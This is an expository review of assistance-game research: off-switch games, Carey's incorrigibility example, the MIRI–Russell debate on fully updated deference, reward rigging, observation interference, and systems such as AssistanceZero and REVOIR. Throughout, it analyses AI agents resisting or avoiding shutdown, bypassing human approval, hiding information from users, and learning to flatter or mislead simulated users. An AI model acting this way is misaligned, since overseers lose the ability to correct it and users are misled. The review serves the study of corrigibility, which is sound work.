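A designer can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want doesn't know which action to propose. The loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has.

The theorem also assumes that consulting the person carries no penalty and that the game ends after one round. Freedman and Gleave examine both assumptions in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. When the robot is 95% confident that its action is good, waiting for a perfectly rational person gains only 0.3, so the robot will act at once if the penalty for interrupting them is larger than that. With more rounds, a robot that is switched off also loses later opportunities. Suppose the robot in the first example could gain another 5 later. Announcing the action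 is worth $0.5 \times (4 + 5) = 4.5$, because the person will switch the robot off for good if the action is bad. The robot does better by dropping the idea without mentioning it, which is worth 5.

People often try to correct a robot just by acting differently, which is a less clear signal than pressing a switch. Lazarski and Fisac show that this can have a limited effect. Suppose every action that is best for the person's real goal is also a best action for another goal. A standard IRL robot that sees the person take one of these actions cannot become certain of the real goal, however rational it assumes the person is, so it may continue to pursue the wrong one.

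### A mistake in the robot's own reward

All of this assumes that the robot's beliefs about $U$ are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when a programmer makes an error. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The person knows $\theta$ and recommends an action. But in 10% of cases, the robot's code has a plus sign instead of the minus. The robot then values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends. In the 5% of cases where the code is wrong and $\theta$ is 1, the risky action loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, which is more than the other cases add.

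An instruction to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty robot still calculates that the risky action is better. Carey tries several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order | Averages 0.9, if the robot cannot avoid the button |
| Add a large reward for shutting down | Robots with the correct sign shut down too, and the average is 0 |
| Pay the robot, on shutdown, what it expected to earn by continuing | Works only if avoiding the button has a cost |

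The last repair fails if the robot can gain even slightly by avoiding the button, for instance by reusing its parts. The hard-coded robot also avoids the button if it can, since it expects the person might press it.

The theorem doesn't apply to these robots because their beliefs can't converge on the truth. Carey argues that this is exactly when people need an off switch, since it is meant to work after every other safeguard has failed. To rely on uncertainty instead, designers would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, without introducing bugs. Carey would rather have shutdown depend on one small module that engineers can verify.

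Testing might well catch an error as extreme as a flipped sign, but subtler errors can have the same effect. The coffee robot that could not represent a calorie budget grew more confident in its mistaken conclusion as it saw more orders, and it could dismiss a press of the off switch as another of its owner's errors. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, and that even if it does, it might not be certain that it will learn people's actual preferences.

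### Fully updated deference

Another limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the robot in their game can learn about $U$ only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. Suppose the robot in the first example can discover $U$ through an investigation that lowers its utility by 0.1. It then gets 1.9 without the person, so it will bypass anyone who errs more than 2% of the time.

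Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make a broader version of this objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that, through some flaw in its design, can only conceive of people wanting a world full of paperclips in their favourite colour. The colour is equally likely to be red or blue, and the AI values the right one at 10 and the wrong one at 0. When people try to switch it off, it expects 5 from guessing the colour. It might expect 6 from letting them, since they would go on to make plenty of things in the colour they like. Accepting shutdown is therefore better than guessing, but the AI can get 10 by resisting and finding out the colour first.

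In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell replied that nobody should build this AI, because its prior gives zero probability to what people really want. If the prior left out the true reward but included one that differed by 0.1%, he argued, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit. He also pointed out that the theorem covers "do nothing and keep observing", since that is itself an action. Unless the robot is sure that observing is harmless, it should announce that plan too and let people object.

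Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It can also predict that point and protect itself in advance. MIRI worries that any learning rule people now know how to state would, after all that evidence, lead the AI to an objective far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that people could safely leave in charge, but that AI still wouldn't let them switch it off.

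Russell's point about observing is convincing while the robot has a lot to learn and the person decides well. It is weaker when the person makes mistakes, as the 2% limit shows. Yudkowsky has the better argument about the later stage. If the prior includes the true reward and the robot interprets people correctly, its refusal to stop will usually be good for them, as with the toddler. If either condition fails, the refusal may be disastrous, and the robot's earlier uncertainty won't prevent it. That uncertainty only gives people time to correct the robot, so the dispute depends on how good a prior anyone can write.

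### Choosing whom to ask

A robot that learns while it acts may influence what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, compare this robot to a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker would earn a reward of 10 and being a doctor would earn 1, each judged by its own standard. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child maximises reward by asking the mother, and so chooses a reward without learning anything.

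Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent cannot shift its result on average. If $h$ is everything that happens and $\bar R(h)$ is the average of the reward functions the agent might adopt after $h$, then

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\bar R(h)$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$. This isn't quite enough. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to have the reward for the other side instead. It still has a 50% chance of each reward, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. They therefore propose a stronger condition, that the reward depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot change. The child meets it if both parents are sure to give the same answer and the child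 doesn't know which. Asking either parent then only reveals the answer.

Rohin Shah replied that an assistance game already meets this condition, since "by construction there is a true (unknown) reward function". A robot that follows Bayes' rule cannot expect to shift its own belief in a direction it chooses. If it knows in advance that the mother will say "banker", her answer gives it no evidence and does not change its belief.

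Armstrong replies in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that the robot still needs assumptions that connect behaviour to reward. Someone who keeps ordering the same hot pot probably likes it, but they could be ordering it because they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant. A person might also refuse heroin if asked, but ask for more after being forced to take it. A robot that assumes people know their reward and act on it has to find a reward that fits both responses, such as "heroin is bad if you ask me first and good if you give it to me first". If the robot finds this plausible, its best policy may be to force heroin on the person, even though it has followed Bayes' rule throughout.

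Shah accepted much of this. He agreed that inferring rewards on the assumption that people are rational is probably unsafe, and said he had meant only to rule out rigging. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, he distinguishes a robot that learns incorrectly from one that "intentionally" rigs its learning. Armstrong answers that the robot would not see its actions as rigging even if people would. Shah's distinction matters to a designer because the two faults need different fixes, but it makes no difference to the person who has been given heroin.

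### When person and robot know different things

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that a robot may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person who shares its reward.

In their example, someone asks an assistant to delete some files. The assistant has code of type A or type B and knows which. The person knows something about which version of the operating system is running. The six combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

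| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version, the assistant's best plan is always to wait. The person allows the code on version 2 and stops it on version 1, where it would lose 0.75 on average. This plan earns 1 over all six combinations.

If the person can see the full version number, the best plan is for the assistant to run code A without asking and wait only when it has code B. The person can then infer from the wait that the code is B, so they can stop it on 1.0 and allow it on the other versions. The average rises to 1.33, compared with 1.17 if the assistant always waited. Seeing the full version number gives the person more information and a better result, but the assistant consults them less. On version 1.1, the assistant runs code A and loses 2, which a person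 who could see the code would have prevented.

Garber and colleagues prove that better information or more communication never lowers the best achievable average payoff, but either can make the assistant defer more or less. They construct games in which letting the assistant send one extra message takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. Always deferring is optimal if the person knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can tell them all of it. If the assistant knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer.

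Garber and colleagues argue that the reward in the model may leave out some of what people care about, in which case an assistant that skips the question is a concern even though its plan maximises the shared reward. They don't know how often such examples occur in practice.

### Hiding things in order to help

An assistant can also affect what the person sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that shares the person's reward would ever hide information. Often it reveals information instead. Lang's RLHF assistant learned to hide installation errors, but in a similar assistance game the best policy turns on error logging so that the person knows whether to go ahead with an experiment.

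In another example, the person chooses from a list of software versions. The assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system, but it can only remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones, so that whatever the person picks will work. If it could tell the person which versions are compatible, it would not need to hide any. Emmons and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the assistant can freely share all it knows, though they note that real messages take time and people can misunderstand them.

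A noisily rational person gives the assistant another reason to withhold information. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual lists the exact values, and a short summary identifies only the better option. With $\beta = 1$, the person gets an average value of 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The manual does worse because a person who learns that the better option is worth only 1 picks the worse one 27% of the time. The gain from withholding the values is small and depends on the assumption that people get careless when little is at stake.

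The assistant may even misrepresent a choice to find out what someone prefers, though it doesn't need to if the person can and does tell it. Emmons and colleagues call all this interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. But few users will know the policy, and they can't tell from a shortened list whether the assistant removed versions that would fail or versions it had wrongly ruled out.

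### Putting deference first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent that defers because of how its objectives are weighted, rather than because it is uncertain. It has five objectives, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. The weights are so far apart that no gain on a lower objective can outweigh a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proves that such an agent defers in the one-round partially observable game, and extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, allowing for small errors in the learned objectives.

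This is close to what Carey asked for, since deference no longer depends on the agent's beliefs about the person's whole reward. Designers still have to specify or teach what counts as deferring, and the agent gets less reward. In the file-deletion example with the full version number, an assistant that always waits gets 1.17 instead of 1.33.

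## Assistance at scale: a Minecraft builder and a language assistant

The off-switch games have one person, a few actions and payoffs that fit in a small table. Lawrence Chan, who worked on the assistive bandit as a student, doubts that the approach extends much beyond such examples. In 2026, Chan thought assistance games had been too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings. By 2022, developers had settled on RLHF, a cruder method in which nobody acts alongside the AI and nothing explicitly represents people's uncertainty about their own preferences. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan adds that even the bandit work only applied a general-purpose optimiser to a tiny game, and left open how a practical algorithm could model a person who is still learning.

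Assistance games are hard to scale for two reasons. The assistant has to plan while unsure of the goal, and there may be far more possible goals than any computer could list. It also needs a realistic model of the person. Two recent systems, one for building houses in Minecraft and one for conversation, show how much of this difficulty remains.

### A house the assistant has not seen

In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley created an assistance game based on Minecraft, in which players build with cubic blocks. The assistant helps a person build a house, but only the person can see the blueprint. The world has 1,100 cells, each holding one of ten types of block, counting air. Both players can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. Each has over 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared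 with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

The reward parameters $\theta$ are the blueprint. If $d(s, \theta)$ is the number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the present structure $s$ into the blueprint, then both players earn

$$d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

when the structure changes from $s$ to $s'$. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Some help requires little knowledge of the blueprint. Once the person has outlined the foundation, for example, the assistant can dig it out. The final decorations require much more.

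Holding the model of the person fixed turns the game into an assistance POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried to solve it with PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO plays many games and makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. This assistant built none of the house, and the simulated person placed and broke 203 blocks with the assistant and 200 without it.

PPO failed because building lowers the expected reward of an assistant that cannot yet guess the blueprint. If 10% of its blocks are right, the average reward per block is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, compared with 0 for doing nothing. The assistant therefore learns to stop building before it has learned what to build. The shared reward also depends on the person's actions, which makes it hard to tell whether the assistant's block helped.

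The researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and adding a training signal for correct blocks. With both changes, the assistant built 7% of the house. The researchers warn that the first change could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded only for its own blocks may earn more by stopping the person from placing blocks.

### Predicting the blueprint and planning around it

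The researchers' own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from learning to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero knows the result of every move and who has won at the end. The Minecraft assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or how much reward a block will earn, so it has to predict both. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs, known as heads:

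- the policy head rates the assistant's possible actions
- the value head estimates the total reward still to come
- the goal head gives, for every cell, the probability that the blueprint has each type of block there
- the human-action head gives the probability of each action the person might take next.

The search simulates an action, predicts the person's response with the human-action head, estimates the reward with the goal head, and continues from the new position. If a block belongs in an empty cell with probability $p$, the expected reward for placing it is $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$. Based on that immediate reward alone, the assistant should place the block if $p$ is above one half.

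After each batch of games, training moves the policy head towards the actions the search chose and the value head towards the rewards the players earned. The other two heads learn from the real blueprint and the person's real actions. Because the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, the researchers also penalised it for departing from its earlier predictions.

The goal head gives ten probabilities for each of the 1,100 cells, or 11,000 numbers, so it doesn't have to list $10^{400}$ houses. These numbers cannot record how cells depend on each other, for example that the walls are either all three blocks high or all four. The network can compensate by revising its predictions for every cell after each move. In one game, the assistant built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others.

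The researchers tested the assistants with the same simulated person on 1,000 games with houses they had not seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with both changes | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training and let the policy head choose every action. The compute-intensive planning is therefore needed only during training, which matters for Chan's objection.

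### Choosing a model of the person

An assistant that learns to work well with a simulated partner can still be useless to a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human partner. Two used reinforcement learning to maximize reward while building a known house. Three learned to imitate people from 18 recorded games by five players, who built alone in half the games and with help from an experienced Minecraft player in the other half. The last three used piKL, which searches for actions that earn reward but favours those that are more probable under the imitation model.

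The table compares one model of each kind with real people building alone. The prediction error is the cross-entropy, which is higher when a model gives low probability to what people did.

| Model | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
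| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-only model builds much too fast. The imitation model predicts single actions best but builds too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulate and lead it into situations the recordings don't cover. The piKL model predicts actions nearly as well and builds at about the right speed. Assistants trained with piKL models also tended to work best with the other models, so the researchers chose one for the rest of their experiments.

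The other reward-only model, trained with PPO, approximated noisily rational choice, the assumption behind most reward learning. Its prediction error was 12.23, the worst of the eight. In a game with thousands of small actions, noisily rational choice predicted people's next actions poorly, and a few hours of recordings can help a great deal. The assumption may still describe how people choose between two routes or two clips.

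### Building with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with one trained in roughly the way developers begin training chatbots. That assistant first learned, without seeing the blueprint, to predict what a builder would do, then learned to imitate the experienced player who had assisted in the recordings. When the piKL model stood in for the person, this assistant built 3% of the house. The AssistanceZero assistant built 26% and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179.

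In the human study, each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice. The other four, in random order, were alone, with each of the two assistants and with a human expert. Participants rated how helpful their partner was on a five-point scale:

| Partner | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assistant trained by imitation | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

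People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, after they removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed several others.

AssistanceZero's advantage over imitation is less impressive because the two assistants had such different amounts of training material. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for the imitation assistant, but it had only about nine games of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated person for as long as they liked. They did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by the full RLHF method. They explain that RLHF for chatbots usually compares single replies, and that more than half of a Minecraft assistant's actions are movements, so a rater could hardly say whether a step left was better than a step up.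 But raters can compare longer clips, as they did for Hopper's backflip. The study shows that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant, but not that RLHF would have produced a worse one.

The researchers also knew the reward during training, because every practice house came with a blueprint and a formula scored every block. The assistant was uncertain about which house the person wanted but never about what makes a house good, so the model doesn't cover a player who decides halfway through that they dislike the blueprint. The method therefore combines a specified reward with a hidden $\theta$. To use it elsewhere, developers need a large collection of realistic goals and a reliable way to score each one.

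### When to ask and when to act

People's goals in conversation can be anything they can put into words, whereas a blueprint is a grid of blocks. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game in which $\theta$ is the user's intent, written as ordinary text. Its method, REVOIR, needs no training. It prompts an existing language model to estimate what the user wants and to work out whether a question would be worth asking.

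In principle, the assistant should update its belief $b$ about the intent by Bayes' rule after each message. But it cannot list every possible intent, and the probability a language model assigns to a message can change because of a typo or the length of the text. REVOIR therefore prompts the model to propose a few intents, five in one experiment, and to score how well each fits the conversation. It then uses the scores as the weights in $b$.

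REVOIR then compares the value of acting now, $V^{\text{act}}(b)$, with the value of asking first:

$$V^{\text{ask}}(b) = E_{\text{answer}}\big[V^{\text{act}}(b')\big] - C,$$

where $b'$ is the belief after the answer and $C$ is the burden on the user of reading the question and replying. To estimate the average, REVOIR draws an intent from its belief, has the language model answer as a user with that intent would, updates the belief and scores the best action. It asks only if $V^{\text{ask}}$ is higher than $V^{\text{act}}$.

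Suppose someone asks for an omelette, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that they want dairy milk in it and a 30% chance that they want non-dairy. The right omelette is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.4. Using dairy milk without asking has an expected value of $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.82$. Asking leads to the right omelette but carries a penalty $C$, so it is worth $1 - C$, and the assistant should ask if $C$ is below 0.18.

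The calculation changes if the user can correct the assistant afterwards. Suppose a correction always leads to the right result but lowers the reward by 0.1, the same as a question. Acting first is then worth $1 - 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.97$, because the user has to correct only three omelettes in ten, while asking is worth 0.90. This reasoning suits factual questions, where a wrong first answer wastes a few seconds, better than omelettes, where a correction uses up more eggs.

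Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions. When the assistant's first answer was final, methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In tests with a smaller model, REVOIR was the only method that needed less clarification overall when users could correct its answers. When GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning was set above low, it asked for very little clarification and seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose its answer, so more time to reason did not produce the same judgement about when to ask.

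The second test took place in a simulated home with over 230 objects, where the assistant cooked meals for users with hidden preferences, such as wanting drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a policy that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that policy. It also satisfied about six percentage points more of the preferences than an assistant that always asked. REVOIR asked few questions even though the researchers set the penalty for each one, $C$, so low that a question was worthwhile if it was expected to raise the share of satisfied preferences by more than 0.05 percentage points.

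The best results relied on a good prior about what people tend to want. REVOIR's prompt included examples of other users and their preferences, and without these examples it satisfied 50–52%. This still beat the fine-tuned policy, but about half of REVOIR's lead came from the examples.

The users in both tests were language models. In the question-answering test, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. This agreement is reasonable evidence that the simulated users judged answers sensibly, but it doesn't show how people react to being questioned. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call testing with real users an important next step.

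REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. If two answers would be useful together but neither would help alone, it won't ask for the first. In the simulated home it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so it could not make Shah's pie crust first and ask about the filling later. The user did none of the cooking. REVOIR can handle goals that people express in words, but it cannot yet work alongside someone and learn from their actions, as the Minecraft assistant does.

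Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, argues that methods which sample many responses at every step are too slow and expensive for agents with long tasks. Even with five possible intents and five possible questions, such a method has to simulate 25 answers before each message. Matsnev instead has the model rate, from 0 to 1, how much essential information the request leaves out, and the agent asks a question when the rating passes a threshold. In household tasks where half the requests were incomplete, this improved a combined measure of missed and unnecessary questions by 36% over the better of two similar methods. The rating takes little compute, but it doesn't depend on how serious a mistake would be, so an agent could be as ready to ask about the colour of a shirt as about the destination of a bank transfer.

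### Helping without working out the goal

Both assistants put much of their effort into working out what the person wants. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, try to avoid this step. Their assistant increases the person's empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions influence what happens later. If $a^H$ is the person's action in state $s$ and $s^+$ is a later state, the measure is the mutual information

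$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = E\left[\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}\right].$$

Suppose a person in a hall is equally likely to try any of four doors. If all four open, the person's choice determines which room they end up in, and the mutual information between the choice and their final location is 2 bits. If boxes block three of the doors, three of the four choices leave the person in the hall, and the mutual information falls to 0.81 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment will move the boxes without needing to know which room the person wants.

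Myers and colleagues proved that empowerment can stand in for reward under certain conditions. If the person is noisily rational, every state is reachable and the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, then for a long enough horizon

$$\sqrt{\text{empowerment}} \le \frac{\beta}{e} \times \text{average reward}.$$

High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. But the average covers every goal the person might have had, and real goals are not spread evenly. Someone who only wants to go through a door that is already open gains nothing when the assistant clears the other three.

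The researchers tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated person. In the most cramped kitchen, their assistant scored 91, compared with 39 for one that inferred a reward and 69 for one that acted at random. The advantage over random behaviour is encouraging. The comparison with reward inference is weaker evidence, because the assistant that inferred a reward did worse than random and so was probably not a strong example of its kind.

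*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an assistant that completes code as a programmer types. A programmer writing predictable code has little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant should write that part and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. To create training examples, the researchers used a language model to find the longest continuation in existing programs whose total probability stayed above a threshold. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5, the running product is 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.46. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

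Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained one that could suggest up to 20 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. Without knowing which was which, 78% said they would rather use the trained one. The trained assistant made fewer and shorter suggestions, and people deleted less of the code they had accepted from it. Still, they accepted only 8% of its suggestions and 6% of the other's. The study shows that people like an assistant that limits its suggestions, but the untrained model was a weak baseline, and everyone worked on one of two short programming problems.

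This approach avoids inferring a reward by using one that the designers wrote. They decided that more influence over the future is good for everyone, but that can conflict with what a particular person wants. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child, which leaves them with fewer choices of holiday. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage the decision for that reason.

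Empowering one person can also conflict with what other people want. An office scheduling assistant, for example, could limit coworkers' options by reserving all the best meeting rooms for its user. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to empower one person in grid worlds where a second person was pursuing their own goals. The assistant reduced the second person's influence in 27–96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. Even in the same worlds, the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, so designers have some control over it.

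### Language models trained with simulated people

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how developers could train language models in assistance games. The person's and the assistant's messages would be the actions, and $\theta$ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play a person who knows the task, and another that also knows it would judge the conversation at the end. The assistant would get no reward for misleading the simulated person unless it also misled the judge. In a coding version, $\theta$ could be a set of tests that the user never sees, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user had missed.

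Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants in much this way. Each conversation had a hidden intent, which the simulated user and the judges could see but the assistant could not. The researchers kept the judges and the starting model the same and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model following written instructions, and another was a model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

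They then asked 283 people to compare the assistants. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the original, untrained assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user 58% of the time. The first assistant had earned higher rewards during training, but it had learned to work with a user unlike real ones, who phrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

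Giving the role-playing user a real opening message and a personality narrowed the gap but did not close it. On a benchmark of real requests, this raised the trained assistant's win rate over the original from 55% to 61%, compared with 68% for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. Using a larger model for the role-playing user brought no clear gain, while a larger fine-tuned user raised the figure to 75%. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) suggests that chatbots are too cooperative and organised when they play users because developers train them to be good assistants.

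The benefits were mostly in open-ended tasks such as creative writing. In mathematics and coding, the choice of simulated user made no significant difference, perhaps because success depends more on solving the problem than on finding out what the user wants. The assistants had three billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones might gain more or less from the same training.

Other researchers are working on the same weakness. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants with simulated users whose requests are deliberately incomplete, then tests them with real users and measures how much effort the conversation takes. However, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tested different ways of introducing less forthcoming users during training, and none served such users better than training with users who gave full information.

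*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) fits simulated users to real conversations and has them estimate how well each conversation is going. These estimates serve as the assistant's reward, so training needs no separate judge and uses less than half as much compute. But the reward again depends on the user's opinion rather than on whether the assistant did the task. If the simulated users are realistic enough to be flattered or misled, the assistant can learn to flatter and mislead them, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did.

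Chan's objection about planning is therefore weaker than it was. Exact solutions are still out of reach, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out that AssistanceZero performs well without any proof that its play is optimal. But neither AssistanceZero nor REVOIR needs an exact solution. The objection about modeling the person remains strong. Laidlaw and colleagues got a good model from 18 recorded games because everyone in them was doing the same kind of task. For a general assistant, Suh and colleagues needed a huge collection of real conversations, and people still preferred the result only 58% of the time.

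A practical assistant may also lack the safety properties that made assistance games attractive. The off-switch theorem is about an agent that remains uncertain about what people want and acts on that uncertainty. Training in assistance games rewards a network for behaving like such an agent in those games, but many different networks could do that, and some might act with complete confidence in an unfamiliar situation. REVOIR at least writes its hypotheses as sentences, so a user who wonders why it used dairy milk can read what else it considered.
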